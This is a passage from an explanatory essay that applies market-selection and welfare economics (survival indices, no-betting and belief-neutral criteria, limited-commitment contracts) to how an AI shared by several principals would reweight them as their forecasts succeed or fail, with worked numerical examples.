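Suppose the chance of rain really is 70 percent every day. On average, each day adds to the logarithm of the ratio between the two traders' weights. The amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the worse forecast from the truth:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082.

The unit is the *nat*, used with natural logarithms. Fifty typical days, 35 of them wet, add up to about 4.1 nats, or a ratio of about 61 to 1. If the traders started with equal weights, the better forecaster now has 98 percent of the total weight.

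The better forecaster can also lose influence over 50 days by chance. If only 30 of the days are wet, it ends with 47 percent of the weight, slightly less than it started with. The probability of a result this bad or worse is about 8 percent.

Small errors take much longer to punish, as the table shows for a true chance of 70 percent.

| The worse forecast | Average loss per observation (nats) | Typical observations until the correct forecaster has 98% |
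|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0823 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.0216 | 180 |
| 65% | 0.0056 | 690 |
| 69% | 0.0002 | 16,500 |

Halving the error in a principal's beliefs makes the loss of influence take about four times as long. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) derive the same pattern in general in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. If a trader's best model is wrong by ε and a rival has the correct model, the trader can expect to keep more than half the wealth for a time that grows at most in proportion to 1/ε².

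A principal who starts with 1 percent of the weight and forecasts correctly will typically need 56 observations to match the weight of one who forecasts 50 percent. Starting weights set by the rules of Nash or Negishi could therefore determine the early years of an agreement but have little influence on the later ones.

In financial markets, though, investors with inaccurate beliefs may take a long time to lose their influence. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) fitted a model to realistic numbers and found selection "excessively slow".

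### When patience beats accuracy

The condition for an efficient allocation contains βᵢᵗ as well as pᵢ(h), so weight also moves toward patient people. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a *survival index*,

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − I(ρᵢ),

where I(ρᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of trader i's beliefs from the truth. They assume that each period's outcome is an independent draw with the same probabilities, and that the total amount to be consumed stays within fixed bounds. Any trader whose index is below the highest then *vanishes*, meaning that its consumption tends to zero.

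Suppose a coin is fair, and one trader knows this but has a discount factor of 0.96. Its index is ln 0.96, or −0.041. A second trader has a discount factor of 0.99 but thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, an error that lowers its index by 0.020 nats per toss. Its index is −0.010 − 0.020 = −0.030, so it outlasts the first trader despite being wrong about the coin. With logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, the second trader would typically have 98 percent of the consumption after about 375 tosses. The first trader would outlast the second if its discount factor were above 0.97.

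(*The Market Organism* contains a slip on this point. Its Corollary 1 has prices converging to the beliefs of the trader with the "minimal" index, but its Theorem 2 requires the maximal one. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, print "maximal". Yan uses a different index, on which the lowest score survives.)

A principal can also lose influence when all the principals agree about the facts but some discount the future more heavily than others. If two principals start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, the patient one has 82 percent of the influence over what happens in the fiftieth period. Critch and Russell's weights would stay fixed in this case, because their formula puts discounting inside the utility functions, but the AI would still increasingly favor the patient principal. The impatient principal has no reason to object, since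 it got more of what it wanted early on.

If all traders are equally patient and none has correct beliefs, the least inaccurate trader eventually holds all the wealth. Suppose two traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin, and the first puts the chance of heads at 60 percent while the second puts it at 30 percent. The first is closer to the truth, so the price of a bet that pays 1 on heads converges to 0.6. If the first trader had kept two thirds of the wealth and the second had kept one third, the price would have been 0.5, the true probability.

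### Principals who learn

The traders discussed so far never update their beliefs. Real principals would learn from the same observations as the AI, and the formula can allow for this. Blume and Easley note in their survey that any fixed procedure for turning past observations into the next forecast is equivalent to having a prior. The AI can therefore multiply together the probabilities that a principal's procedure gave to each observation in turn, even if the principal doesn't know Bayes' rule.

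A principal that starts with inaccurate beliefs can keep some influence if it learns. Suppose laboratories A and B each consider a short list of models, and the true model is on both lists. At signing, A gave it a probability of 0.2 and B gave it 0.8. Both will eventually become almost certain of it, so their predictions will converge and the ratio of A's weight to B's will settle at a quarter of its starting value. If they started with equal weights, A permanently keeps 20 percent of the total weight.

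If two principals each estimate unknown quantities from a continuous range, the one with more quantities to estimate learns more slowly and eventually loses all influence, even though its forecasts also converge to the truth. With two extra quantities, the odds against it grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations, which is far slower than the exponential growth caused by a fixed error in a principal's beliefs.

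Easley and colleagues compared Bayesians with *no-regret learners*, algorithms that, unlike Bayesians, need no list of possible models. They adjust their bets so that their average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. But a no-regret learner's total shortfall against that strategy can keep growing, even if only logarithmically with time, and in that case it loses everything to a Bayesian whose list includes the true model. A Bayesian whose list omits the true model loses everything to the no-regret learner, however small the error.

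So a principal should put many models on its list. If it gives the true model a probability of only 1 percent, it loses at most 4.6 nats over the whole life of the agreement. A principal stuck with the 50 percent forecast when the truth is 70 percent loses that much in 56 observations and keeps losing after that.

The world may also change after a Bayesian has become nearly certain of one model, and the Bayesian then takes a long time to switch to another. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every model's probability after each update, so that none comes too close to zero. The amount shrinks with the square of the time elapsed, so the total loss stays bounded in a stable world.

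### Where inaccurate traders survive

If two traders' beliefs are equally inaccurate, neither loses influence permanently. Suppose a coin is fair, and one trader puts the chance of heads at 60 percent and the other at 40. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's weight to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal weights, 55 heads in 100 tosses leaves the first trader with 98 percent of the weight. The chance that one of them is at least that far ahead after 100 tosses is more than a third. Over unlimited time, each trader repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the weight and then loses it to the other.

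Blume and Easley proved in their conference draft that a trader who ties for the highest index can still vanish if its beliefs lie in the middle of the others' and at least four outcomes are possible each period. This happens because, at almost any time, one of the traders with more extreme beliefs is having a lucky run. Even a trader whose beliefs are exactly right can vanish this way if it is less patient than the rest.

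Inaccurate traders can also survive if they mix their own fixed views with the market's consensus, as they do in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019). Suppose the traders who put heads at 60 and 30 percent now each give the consensus nine tenths of the weight in their forecasts. If the first trader has nearly all the wealth, the consensus is close to 60 percent and the second trader forecasts about 57, which is nearer the truth, so the second trader gains. If the second has nearly all the wealth, the consensus is close to 30 percent and the first forecasts about 33, so the first gains for the same reason. Neither can vanish, and the consensus ends up more accurate than either trader's own view.

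Principals who adjusted their forecasts toward the AI's weighted average might keep their influence in the same way. They would have to include this habit in the priors they gave the AI, since the formula scores the forecasts they said they would make.

Other exceptions arise because people can't make the bets they want. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two traders start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, and the other is certain that it triples. The optimist saves more, and by the tenth period the correct trader has less than 3 percent of their combined wealth. The correct trader can't profit from the optimist's mistake because nobody sells a bet against tripling. An efficient AI settles every bet its principals would like to make on what it observes, so this exception applies only if their agreement rules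 out some bets, perhaps for fairness.

Growth in the total also matters. Suppose two traders are equally patient, but one correctly believes the coin is fair and has logarithmic utility, while the other believes heads has a 60 percent chance and has square-root utility. As the total grows, extra consumption loses its value more slowly for the second trader, so an efficient allocation gives that trader more of the later gains. By the survey's formula, the mistaken trader ends up with almost everything if the total grows by more than about 4.2 percent per toss. If tosses came once a year, a shared AI's computing capacity could easily grow that fast.

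These results assume that people maximize expected utility, added up over time. Under that assumption, a single feature of the utility function determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. *Recursive preferences* separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that for many plausible combinations of the two, the less accurate person takes over or both survive. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, finds that survival depends both on how people shift consumption between periods and on how they shift it between outcomes, so a person who loses ground through shifts between outcomes can make it up through shifts between periods. Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes expected utility, so it doesn't cover principals with recursive preferences.

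People who decline to bet may keep their share too. Blume and Easley report work by Scott Condie on traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each choice by the ones that make it look worst. If the total to be divided never varies, these traders can avoid all risk and survive alongside people whose beliefs are correct.

Better information is a different advantage from better beliefs. *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) studies traders who interpret evidence correctly but don't all receive it. When an informed trader is rich, its purchases move prices enough to reveal what it knows, and the other traders learn it too. A trader who always receives less information than a rival can therefore survive. The principals of an AI might likewise learn what the most influential principal believes by observing the AI's behaviour.

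With a very large number of traders, some will be lucky. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines a trader for every possible sequence of coin tosses, each certain that its own sequence will occur. Ten tosses require 1,024 such traders. If one more trader knows that the coin is fair, and all 1,025 start with equal weights, then after ten tosses the trader whose sequence came up has all the weight except the fair-coin trader's 1/1,025, which hasn't changed. Massari's main model has a continuum of traders, and in it those with correct beliefs can lose all their weight while prices still become accurate. This isn't a concern for two states sharing an AI, but it might be for a company that treated millions of users as separate principals.

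*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses a simpler kind of model, based on an equation from evolutionary biology in which a type of trader becomes more common when it does better than average. Whether less rational traders persist depends on each type's costs and on how the types affect each other. Blume and Easley had criticized earlier uses of this equation, suspecting that economists choose it mainly because it is familiar from game theory. The equation also doesn't describe efficient contracts, so it has little bearing on what an efficient AI would do.

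### How much carries over to a shared AI

The exponential loss of weight carries over directly because it depends only on efficiency and the principals' priors. But whether a principal ends up with nothing depends on how many observations the AI makes, how the utility functions behave near zero, and how often the principals' predictions differ.

An agreement to share an AI will last for a limited time. If laboratory A is right about the risk of fire in its data centre and starts with the same weight as laboratory B, it will typically need about 240 years to reach 98 percent of the total weight. On such questions, a mistaken principal would keep much of its influence for as long as the agreement lasted.

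But an AI can make observations much more often than once a year. Suppose the AI checks every minute for a routine event that B gives a 65 percent chance, when the true chance is 70 percent. B's share of the weight would fall to 2 percent in under twelve hours. Each principal has only one weight, so B would also lose its influence over everything else the AI does, including matters on which B's judgment was excellent. Principals would be wise to agree on common forecasts for routine matters before they sign.

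Market models usually assume that the first small amount of consumption is extremely valuable, so an efficient allocation never cuts anyone off completely, and a loser's share only shrinks toward zero. With square-root utility, for instance, a laboratory with 2 percent of the weight still gets about 0.04 percent of the AI's time. In the cake example, by contrast, Bob can lose everything after one observation while he still has a tenth of the weight, because he finds having no cake tolerable.

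Accurate forecasters gain influence in the long run because their luck averages out over many observations. But two states may agree about almost everything the AI will see and disagree only about whether a certain neighbour will attack in the next ten years. That question will be answered only once, so luck has no chance to average out. Similarly, even if Bob's probability of a green cake was exactly right, the cake will be red one time in ten. If it is red, and he and Alice agree about everything the AI observes afterward, his weight will stay at 0.1.

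## Should a mistaken belief cost a principal its influence?

A single red cake can leave Bob with little influence over the robot, even if his estimate of the chances was sensible. Other principals lose influence because their beliefs were wrong. In both cases, the principal might complain that the AI now neglects what he wants because of what he once believed, and the obvious reply is that he agreed to this.

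### The case for settling the bet

Alice and Bob both knew the terms. Each expected 27 from the bet and only 20 from an even split, so forbidding the bet would have given both of them a policy they liked less.

Without the bet, they might also have failed to reach an agreement. Suppose that without the robot they would fight over the cake and squash it, leaving it worth only 25 to the winner. Each is 90 percent sure of winning, so each expects 22.5 from a fight. Both would then reject a robot that always splits the cake but accept the bet. Two states that each expect to win an arms race could be in the same position.

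Critch told Filan that negotiators don't know exactly how good the other side's alternative to a deal is, so every improvement they leave out of a plan raises the chance that someone rejects it. He values Pareto optimality mainly for that reason.

Critch's reservation about the formula is that an efficient policy rewards whoever was better informed at signing. His example is a podcast guest who agrees to use some recording software only because he assumes it respects his privacy, while the host knows it doesn't. The guest's mistake hurts him later. A shared AI could settle a bet like this at every step for as long as it runs. Critch said that if someone simply ran the formula, everyone might sign enthusiastically, and those with wrong beliefs could end up "really screwed over".

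Filan pointed out that people already live with institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch answered that many people don't accept the stock market, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. Filan noted that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market, but Critch replied that nobody becomes a billionaire that way.

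Still, a shared AI could offer something similar. A principal that adopts the weighted average of the other principals' forecasts keeps exactly its starting weight, whatever the AI observes. In return, the principal has to let the AI use those forecasts when judging what would serve that principal best.

### Unanimity for contradictory reasons

Consent is a weaker argument when people agree for reasons that can't all be true. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) imagine a plan to renovate the pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town supports it because they think it will bring crowds of tourists and their money, and the other half because they think it will make the centre more pleasant without bringing crowds. Everybody knows that half the town will be disappointed, and they disagree only about which half. The economist Philippe Mongin calls this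 *spurious unanimity*, which means that people agree on a choice only because they hold contradictory beliefs.

Blume and colleagues also give a numerical example. Policy A produces outcome a if some event E happens and outcome b if it doesn't, and policy B does the reverse. Person 1 values a at 1 and b at 0, while person 2 values a at 0 and b at 1. Person 1 gives E a probability of 0.99, and person 2 gives it 0.01. Each therefore expects 0.99 from policy A and 0.01 from policy B, so both choose A. Yet under either policy, one of them will get 1 and the other 0. If they shared a probability p for E, policy A would be worth p to person 1 and 1 − p to person 2, so they would prefer different policies unless p were one half, when both would be indifferent.

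Their unanimity is therefore no reason to think that A is better than B, although choosing A does no harm overall. The cake bet, however, is harmful because Alice and Bob give up a split that would have been worth 20 to each of them.

Blume and colleagues prove a general result about people who divide a good over time. Suppose two people assign different probabilities to some history, and each gets a share of the good. Any division that is efficient by their own beliefs is then inefficient under any single set of probabilities, including the true one.

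The proof compares histories of the same length. Under a single set of probabilities, efficiency requires the ratio of the two people's marginal utilities to be the same in every such history, because the history's probability cancels out. When each person uses their own beliefs, efficiency requires that ratio to vary in proportion to P₂(h)/P₁(h), the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the history h. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so P₂(h)/P₁(h) can be the same for every history only if it is always 1, which means the two people agree. If they disagree, it differs between histories, and no division can meet both requirements.

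The proof assumes smooth utility functions, which Alice and Bob don't have, but their bet on the cake is wasteful in the same way, even if one of them has perfect judgment. Suppose the chance of a red cake is 0.9, as Alice believes. The bet then gives Alice an expected utility of 27 and Bob 3. If the robot instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and split it otherwise, Alice would still expect 27 and Bob would expect 6.

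As a corollary, if all principals are equally patient and the total to be divided stays within fixed bounds, a division that is efficient under the true probabilities never shrinks anyone's share toward zero. An AI that gradually cuts off a principal with inaccurate beliefs is therefore efficient only under the beliefs the principals held at signing.

But the principals may not know which policy would be better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In another example from Blume and colleagues, two people with logarithmic utility put the chance of an event at 60 and 40 percent. Under their bet, the first gets 60 percent of the good if the event happens and 40 percent if it doesn't. An even split would be better for both only if the true chance is between about 45 and 55 percent. If the true chance is 60 percent, a fixed division of 52 to 48 would be better for both, but nobody could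 know that when the bet was made.

### Two stricter tests

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) distinguishes trades based on tastes from trades based on beliefs, although the mathematics of the two is identical. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap fruit without either being mistaken. But if they bet on next year's oil price because one thinks it will probably be above $100 and the other thinks it probably won't, they can't both be right.

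Under their *no-betting criterion*, a change is an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it. If p is the probability of a red cake, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. The bet is at least as good as a split for Alice only if p is at least 2/3, and for Bob only if p is at most 1/3. No value of p meets both conditions, so the bet fails the criterion.

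People who disagree can still make other deals. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, a founder is 90 percent sure that her company will succeed but can't bear the risk of investing her own money. An investor puts the chance at 30 percent but cares less about risk, and buys half the profit. Both would still want the deal if the investor shared her belief, so it passes the test.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that the shared-belief test is equivalent to a test on weights, which an engineer can run without knowing what anyone believes. A suitable belief exists exactly when, for every set of weights on the people affected, the change raises the weighted sum in at least one possible state. With equal weights, the bet produces a total of 30 whether the cake is red or green, and the split produces 40, so the bet fails.

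Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a different test and illustrate it with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90 percent sure that a pillow contained natural down, and Wilson was 90 percent sure that it didn't. They agreed to bet $100, but they could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected a profit of $35, although together they were certain to lose the $50 cost of the pillow.

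A planner using the *belief-neutral criterion* evaluates everyone's welfare with the same probability, and repeats this for every mixture of the participants' beliefs. One option is better than another if its weighted total is higher every time. With equal weights, the bet on the cake totals 30 and the split totals 40 whatever the probability, so the split is better.

This conclusion depends on the weights. If Alice's weight is above 17/24 (about 0.71), the bet has a higher weighted total than the split when p is 0.9 and a lower one when p is 0.1, so the criterion doesn't rank them. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore offer a second version that needs no weights. A policy is inefficient in this version if, for every mixture of beliefs, some alternative would benefit someone and hurt nobody. The alternative can differ between mixtures. The bet on the cake is inefficient in this sense, since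 the split is better for both at p = 0.5 and the 70–30 lottery is better for Bob at p = 0.9.

They also have an answer to the argument from consent. By Alice's beliefs, the bet raises her own expected utility by 7 and lowers Bob's by 17, and Bob believes the reverse. So each of them signs in the expectation of costing the other more than they gain. Brunnermeier and colleagues compare this to an *externality*, a harm that one person's choice imposes on others, which even libertarians think can justify a restriction. (One of the three disagrees with using the word this way.)

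### Objections to the tests

Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that the belief-neutral criterion is paternalistic, because it ignores what people prefer given their own beliefs. They limit it to cases where people's beliefs conflict and the planner has good evidence that some of those beliefs are distorted. If Stiglitz and Wilson were betting for fun, the planner could find out by asking them. The criterion gives no grounds to stop someone from putting all her savings into one company's shares, even though doing so may be unwise.

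Gilboa and colleagues reply that the objection is much weaker when people bet with what belongs to others. Even someone who thinks adults should be free to gamble would be troubled by a pension fund that accepted half the market's return because it had adopted unusually optimistic beliefs. Governments negotiating over an AI are like the pension fund, because their citizens will bear much of the loss if their forecasts are wrong.

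It may also be hard to tell a bet from a trade based on tastes. Suppose Alice said she thought red and green equally likely but enjoyed a red cake nine times as much as a green one. She would make the same choices between policies for the robot, but giving her the red cake would be as reasonable as giving the apple to the person who likes apples. Blume and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which description is correct. The tests therefore depend on principals reporting their tastes honestly.

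Both criteria also leave some choices undecided. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the pillow example so that Wilson is 90 percent sure the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would bring a public benefit of $100. The bet is then wasteful by Stiglitz's beliefs and useful by Wilson's. The belief-neutral criterion doesn't rank it, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

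The no-betting criterion can keep principals from adopting a bet, but it gives them no reason to undo one they have already signed. If Alice and Bob have signed the bet, replacing it with a split doesn't count as an improvement, because both still prefer the bet.

The test's result also depends on which events are listed as possible. Suppose that, if the cake turned out to be blue, the bet provided a second one so that Alice and Bob each got a cake. Both think a blue cake is impossible, but a shared belief that it will be blue would now support the bet. Gilboa and colleagues accept this consequence of considering every possible belief. They don't restrict the test to mixtures of the participants' beliefs because, if some of those beliefs must be wrong, all of them may be.

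A series of changes can each pass the no-betting test and still add up to a bet. Suppose the principals consider two amendments to a policy, with these effects on their utilities:

| | If red: Alice | If red: Bob | If green: Alice | If green: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment 1 | +5 | +1 | −12 | +5 |
| Amendment 2 | +5 | −12 | +1 | +5 |
| Both | +10 | −11 | −11 | +10 |

Alice and Bob both favour each amendment under their original beliefs. A shared belief that the cake is red supports the first, and a shared belief that it is green supports the second. But adopting both lowers the total by 1 whatever the cake's colour, so no shared belief supports the combination. Economists call such a ranking *intransitive*. Blume and colleagues see a general dilemma between requiring a change to be an improvement under every plausible belief, which allows few comparisons, and letting each comparison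 use a different belief, which may make the ranking intransitive. Principals who use the no-betting test should therefore compare each new proposal with their original agreement as well as with the latest version.

The most serious drawback is that agreements may fail. If the colour of the cake and the result of the fight were both even chances, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them and the fight 12.5, so the bet passes the no-betting test when the alternative is a fight. It fails when the alternative is a split. The totals are 25 for the fight, 30 for the bet and 40 for the split. Anyone who wants to protect Bob by banning the bet should first make sure that he and Alice won't fight instead.

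Economists are still revising both criteria. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting definition may be too narrow for people who don't hold exact probabilities. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on the belief-neutral approach and studies how a planner should choose among conflicting beliefs when any of them may be misspecified.

### Which limits on betting help?

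Blume and colleagues simulated markets with various limits on trade. Two people divide a fixed total each period, and chance decides which of them gets an income of two thirds and which gets one third. Each therefore has a good reason to buy insurance from the other, but they may also disagree about the chances and bet.

The team let each person's belief about the chance of one outcome range from 45 to 55 percent, and judged each market by how the worse-off person fared under the least favourable beliefs. The table converts each market's score into the constant share of the total that would be equally good for that person.

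| Market | True chance 50% | True chance 45% |
|---|---|---|
| People can trade on anything | 0.468 | 0.393 |
| The same, with a tax on trades | 0.481 | 0.448 |
| The same, with debts limited to two years' average income | 0.480 | 0.471 |
| People can only save and borrow | 0.497 | 0.480 |

Every restriction on trade helped, and the simplest market, where people can only save and borrow, did best. People in that market can't insure against a bad outcome, but they can't ruin themselves by betting either. Unrestricted trade did better than this only when everyone's beliefs were very close to the truth, for instance within one percentage point of a true chance of 50 percent.

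A tax slows a mistaken person's losses but doesn't cap them as a debt limit does. The tax did worse than the debt limit when the true chance was 45 percent because it also makes insurance more expensive and slows recovery after a run of losses. The best debt limit was 36 percent of a year's average income, slightly more than the 33 percent that people with the same beliefs would borrow to insure themselves.

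The mistaken person may not see any need for protection. In one simulation, the true chance was 50 percent and one person believed it was 55. That person's share fell from 0.493 to 0.432 on average over 100 periods of unrestricted trade. Halfway through, the person would have blamed the losses on bad luck and expected to prosper from then on.

The simulations assume that restrictions don't affect how much there is to divide. Blume and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of the simulations, and they offer the effect sizes only as illustrations.

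A shared AI could do better than any of these markets because it can provide insurance without taking bets, whereas people in a market use the same contracts for both. If the AI divided the total between two people by equal, fixed weights, each would get half in every period. It would be hard to get people who disagree to sign up for this, because each would expect more from a policy that let them bet.

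### Partial remedies

Principals could share their evidence before they sign, which would settle disagreements like the one over the icing. Critch told Filan he would like the institutions that govern powerful AI to have ways to do this, perhaps with a small payment to those that knew more at the start. He could imagine people one day having a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education. But sharing information takes work, and some knowledge is hard to put into words.

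The principals could also set a floor below which no weight can fall. A floor would let a principal recover if its predictions improved, as the debt limit did in the simulations. But it may protect a principal much less than it seems. In the cake example, a floor of 0.3 would not help Bob, who would still get no cake if it was red. A floor of 0.35 would make the robot split every cake, which would eliminate the bet. For the two laboratories whose utilities are the square roots of their shares of the AI's time, a floor of 0.2 guarantees each laboratory only about 6 percent of that time, and guaranteeing 20 percent takes a floor of one third.

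It would be more reliable to guarantee an outcome. Suppose the robot settles the bet with probability one half and otherwise splits the cake. The winner then expects 25 and the loser 10. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect

0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5,

which is still more than the 22.5 they expect from a fight. The total is 35, halfway between the bet and the split. So they can keep the agreement while giving up only half as much as they would under the full bet. A negotiator who knew their alternatives exactly could make the stake smaller still.

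Finally, the principals could forbid bets on matters unrelated to the AI's task, such as the colour of the cake or the birth year in Critch and Russell's trivia bet. Another corollary in Blume and colleagues supports this rule. If the total and everyone's income are the same in two states, a division that is efficient under the true probabilities splits the total the same way in both. The AI would still use its observations to make predictions, but it would not shift weight because of irrelevant ones.

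Relevant events are a harder case, because the principals may need the AI to respond to them. Suppose a fire in laboratory A's data centre would double the value of the shared AI's time to A. With equal, fixed weights, the AI would give A 80 percent of its time after a fire. Under the efficient policy, A's weight would fall to 0.048 because A had thought a fire so unlikely. A would then get about 1 percent of the time when it needed the AI most. In exchange, A would get 51 percent of the time instead of 50 in the first year without a fire.

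## How do weights change when a losing principal can walk away?

After a fire, laboratory A would have about 1 percent of the shared AI's time. It might then take its staff and remaining chips elsewhere, which the theorem doesn't account for. Desai and colleagues judge a policy by what the principals expect before the AI acts, so a policy can satisfy both laboratories at signing and later leave one of them with less than it could get alone. Critch and Russell recognize that settling bets helps only if the principals still uphold the contract once they know who won. They leave the case of principals who keep some control over the AI after building it to later work. A principal has the most reason to use that control when it can see that it has lost, as the loser could on the frozen lake.

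Economists' main result about agreements that no court will enforce is that an efficient one keeps the weights fixed until someone would otherwise leave, then raises that person's weight just enough to make them stay.

### The smallest change that keeps everyone in

In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) study two farming households that help each other after bad harvests. A household that refuses to help loses all future help, and its neighbours may punish it. It therefore gives only while the help it expects later is worth more to it than what it gives now.

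If the households have weights w₁ and w₂, an efficient division of the harvest makes w₁u₁′ equal to w₂u₂′, where u₁′ and u₂′ are their marginal utilities. The ratio u₂′/u₁′ then equals w₁/w₂, so it can stand in for the weights. For each possible harvest, both households would stay if the ratio fell within a certain range. Ligon and colleagues prove that an efficient agreement keeps last year's ratio if it lies within this year's range, and otherwise moves it to the nearest end of the range, where one household is indifferent between staying and leaving.

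They tested the rule on records from three Indian villages. It accounted for how a household's consumption responds to its income, and it predicted consumption better than a model in which everyone shares risk fully. But wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. The test was also somewhat easy to pass, because they chose the levels of patience, risk aversion and punishment that best fitted the data.

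Now apply the rule to the two laboratories. They start with equal weights, and the AI observes something to which A had given a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The weights move to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives A a utility of 0.99 a year and B 0.11. Suppose B could get 0.3 a year by itself. The AI has to raise B's utility to 0.3, which leaves A with √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954. B's weight is then

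0.3 / (0.954 + 0.3) ≈ 0.24.

B's share of the AI's time rises from about 1 percent to 9 percent, but A's utility falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, because the last few hours were worth little to A. If A could get more than 0.954 alone, no weights would keep both laboratories in the agreement.

The increase in B's weight is permanent, even if B's alternative later disappears, because A does better when B's gain is spread over time. Suppose an investor offers B a deal worth 3 units of utility over the next ten years, and the offer expires this year. The AI can match it by giving B 0.3 in each of the ten years, which leaves A with a total of 9.54. If it instead gave B 0.74 for three years and then went back to 0.11, B would still get 3 in total, but A would get only 8.97.

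The figure of 0.24 applies if the AI will learn nothing more that is relevant to the laboratories' disagreement. Suppose the agreement has two years to run, and the AI will restore equal weights if next year's evidence favours B, which B thinks is 90 percent likely. If the evidence goes against B, the AI will give it 0.3. B therefore expects 0.11 this year and 0.67 next year, a total of 0.78, which is more than the 0.6 it could get by leaving now. B stays, and its weight can remain at 0.1 for now. A confident principal will accept a low weight for longer than one that has begun to doubt itself, even if its confidence is mistaken.

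### Recording promises as weights

An AI that makes promises like these can't plan with the usual Bellman equation, which accounts only for the present and future. B may have stayed last year because the AI promised B more this year, and a planner that started afresh each year would have no reason to keep that promise. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) solves this problem by carrying past promises forward as weights.

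Each principal's right to leave is a constraint on the policy, and each constraint has a multiplier ν, which is zero unless the principal would otherwise leave. When we collect all the terms that multiply principal i's utility after a history h, its weight (before scaling) is

Pᵢ(h) × [wᵢ + the sum of principal i's multipliers so far].

The first factor is the probability of the observations under the principal's prior, as in Critch and Russell's formula. The bracket records what the AI has had to promise the principal to stop it from leaving. In the example, both brackets start at 0.5. B's rises to about 1.42, so the unscaled weights are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A and 0.1 × 1.42 = 0.142 for B, which again gives B 24 percent of the total. In *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, Marimon and Werner (2021) analyse a partnership in which everyone has the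 same beliefs, so only the bracket affects the partners' relative weights. The bracket never falls, and it rises only when a partner would otherwise leave.

Marimon and Werner also discuss a flaw in the method that Matthias Messner and Nicola Pavoni discovered. Take the two firms that care only about money, and suppose their AI earns 100 a year and the second firm could earn 30 alone. If the first firm starts with the larger weight, the method raises the second firm's weight until the two are equal. At equal weights, every division of the money gives the same weighted sum. A program that stores only the weights may then pay the second firm nothing this year and plan to make up for it later. Because the plan isn't stored, the program can do the same thing the next year, and every year after that. Each step looks optimal, but the second firm never gets any money. Marimon and Werner fix this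 by having the program also store the utility it has promised each partner and choose only among divisions that keep the promise.

### Smaller bets at signing

Both laboratories can foresee this when they sign. Neither can credibly promise to accept less than its alternative, so they can't make the full bet. The table shows the efficient policy if they start with equal weights, disagree as before (0.9 against 0.1), and have equally good alternatives.

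| What each could get alone | Loser's share of time | Winner's utility | Loser's utility | What each expects at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 or less | 1% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.906 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.829 |
| 0.707 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 |

The laboratories lose something from being free to leave, judged by their own beliefs. But if the event they disagree about actually has a 50% chance, the full bet is worth an average of 0.55 to each of them, while the bet with an alternative of 0.3 is worth 0.63. The right to leave protects a mistaken principal in the same way as a guaranteed outcome, without anyone having to write the guarantee into the contract.

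The laboratories could make larger bets if leaving carried a larger penalty. Ligon and colleagues prove that if the penalties are heavy enough, households can share risk fully, however they divide the gains. Patience also helps, because a patient household puts more value on the help it would lose. With no penalties and very little patience, the households share nothing. To create a penalty, each laboratory could pay a deposit that it forfeits if it leaves. If B's deposit were worth 0.1 a year to it, its alternative would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and its weight would have to rise only to 0.17. With a deposit worth 0.19, B would stay at its original weight of 0.1.

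### Mistaken principals keep some influence

Patience has a different effect when people disagree about the facts. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that people with the same information end up sharing risk fully if they are patient enough, so the right to leave eventually stops making a difference. Less patient people never share risk fully. Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, study two people who disagree and can leave. After each observation, the weights move toward the better forecaster, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, but neither person's weight falls below the minimum at which they would stay. Beker and Espino report that for a large class of conflicting beliefs, the resulting policy never becomes the one that would be efficient if nobody could leave.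 Fully efficient betting would eventually require one person to give up more than they would accept.

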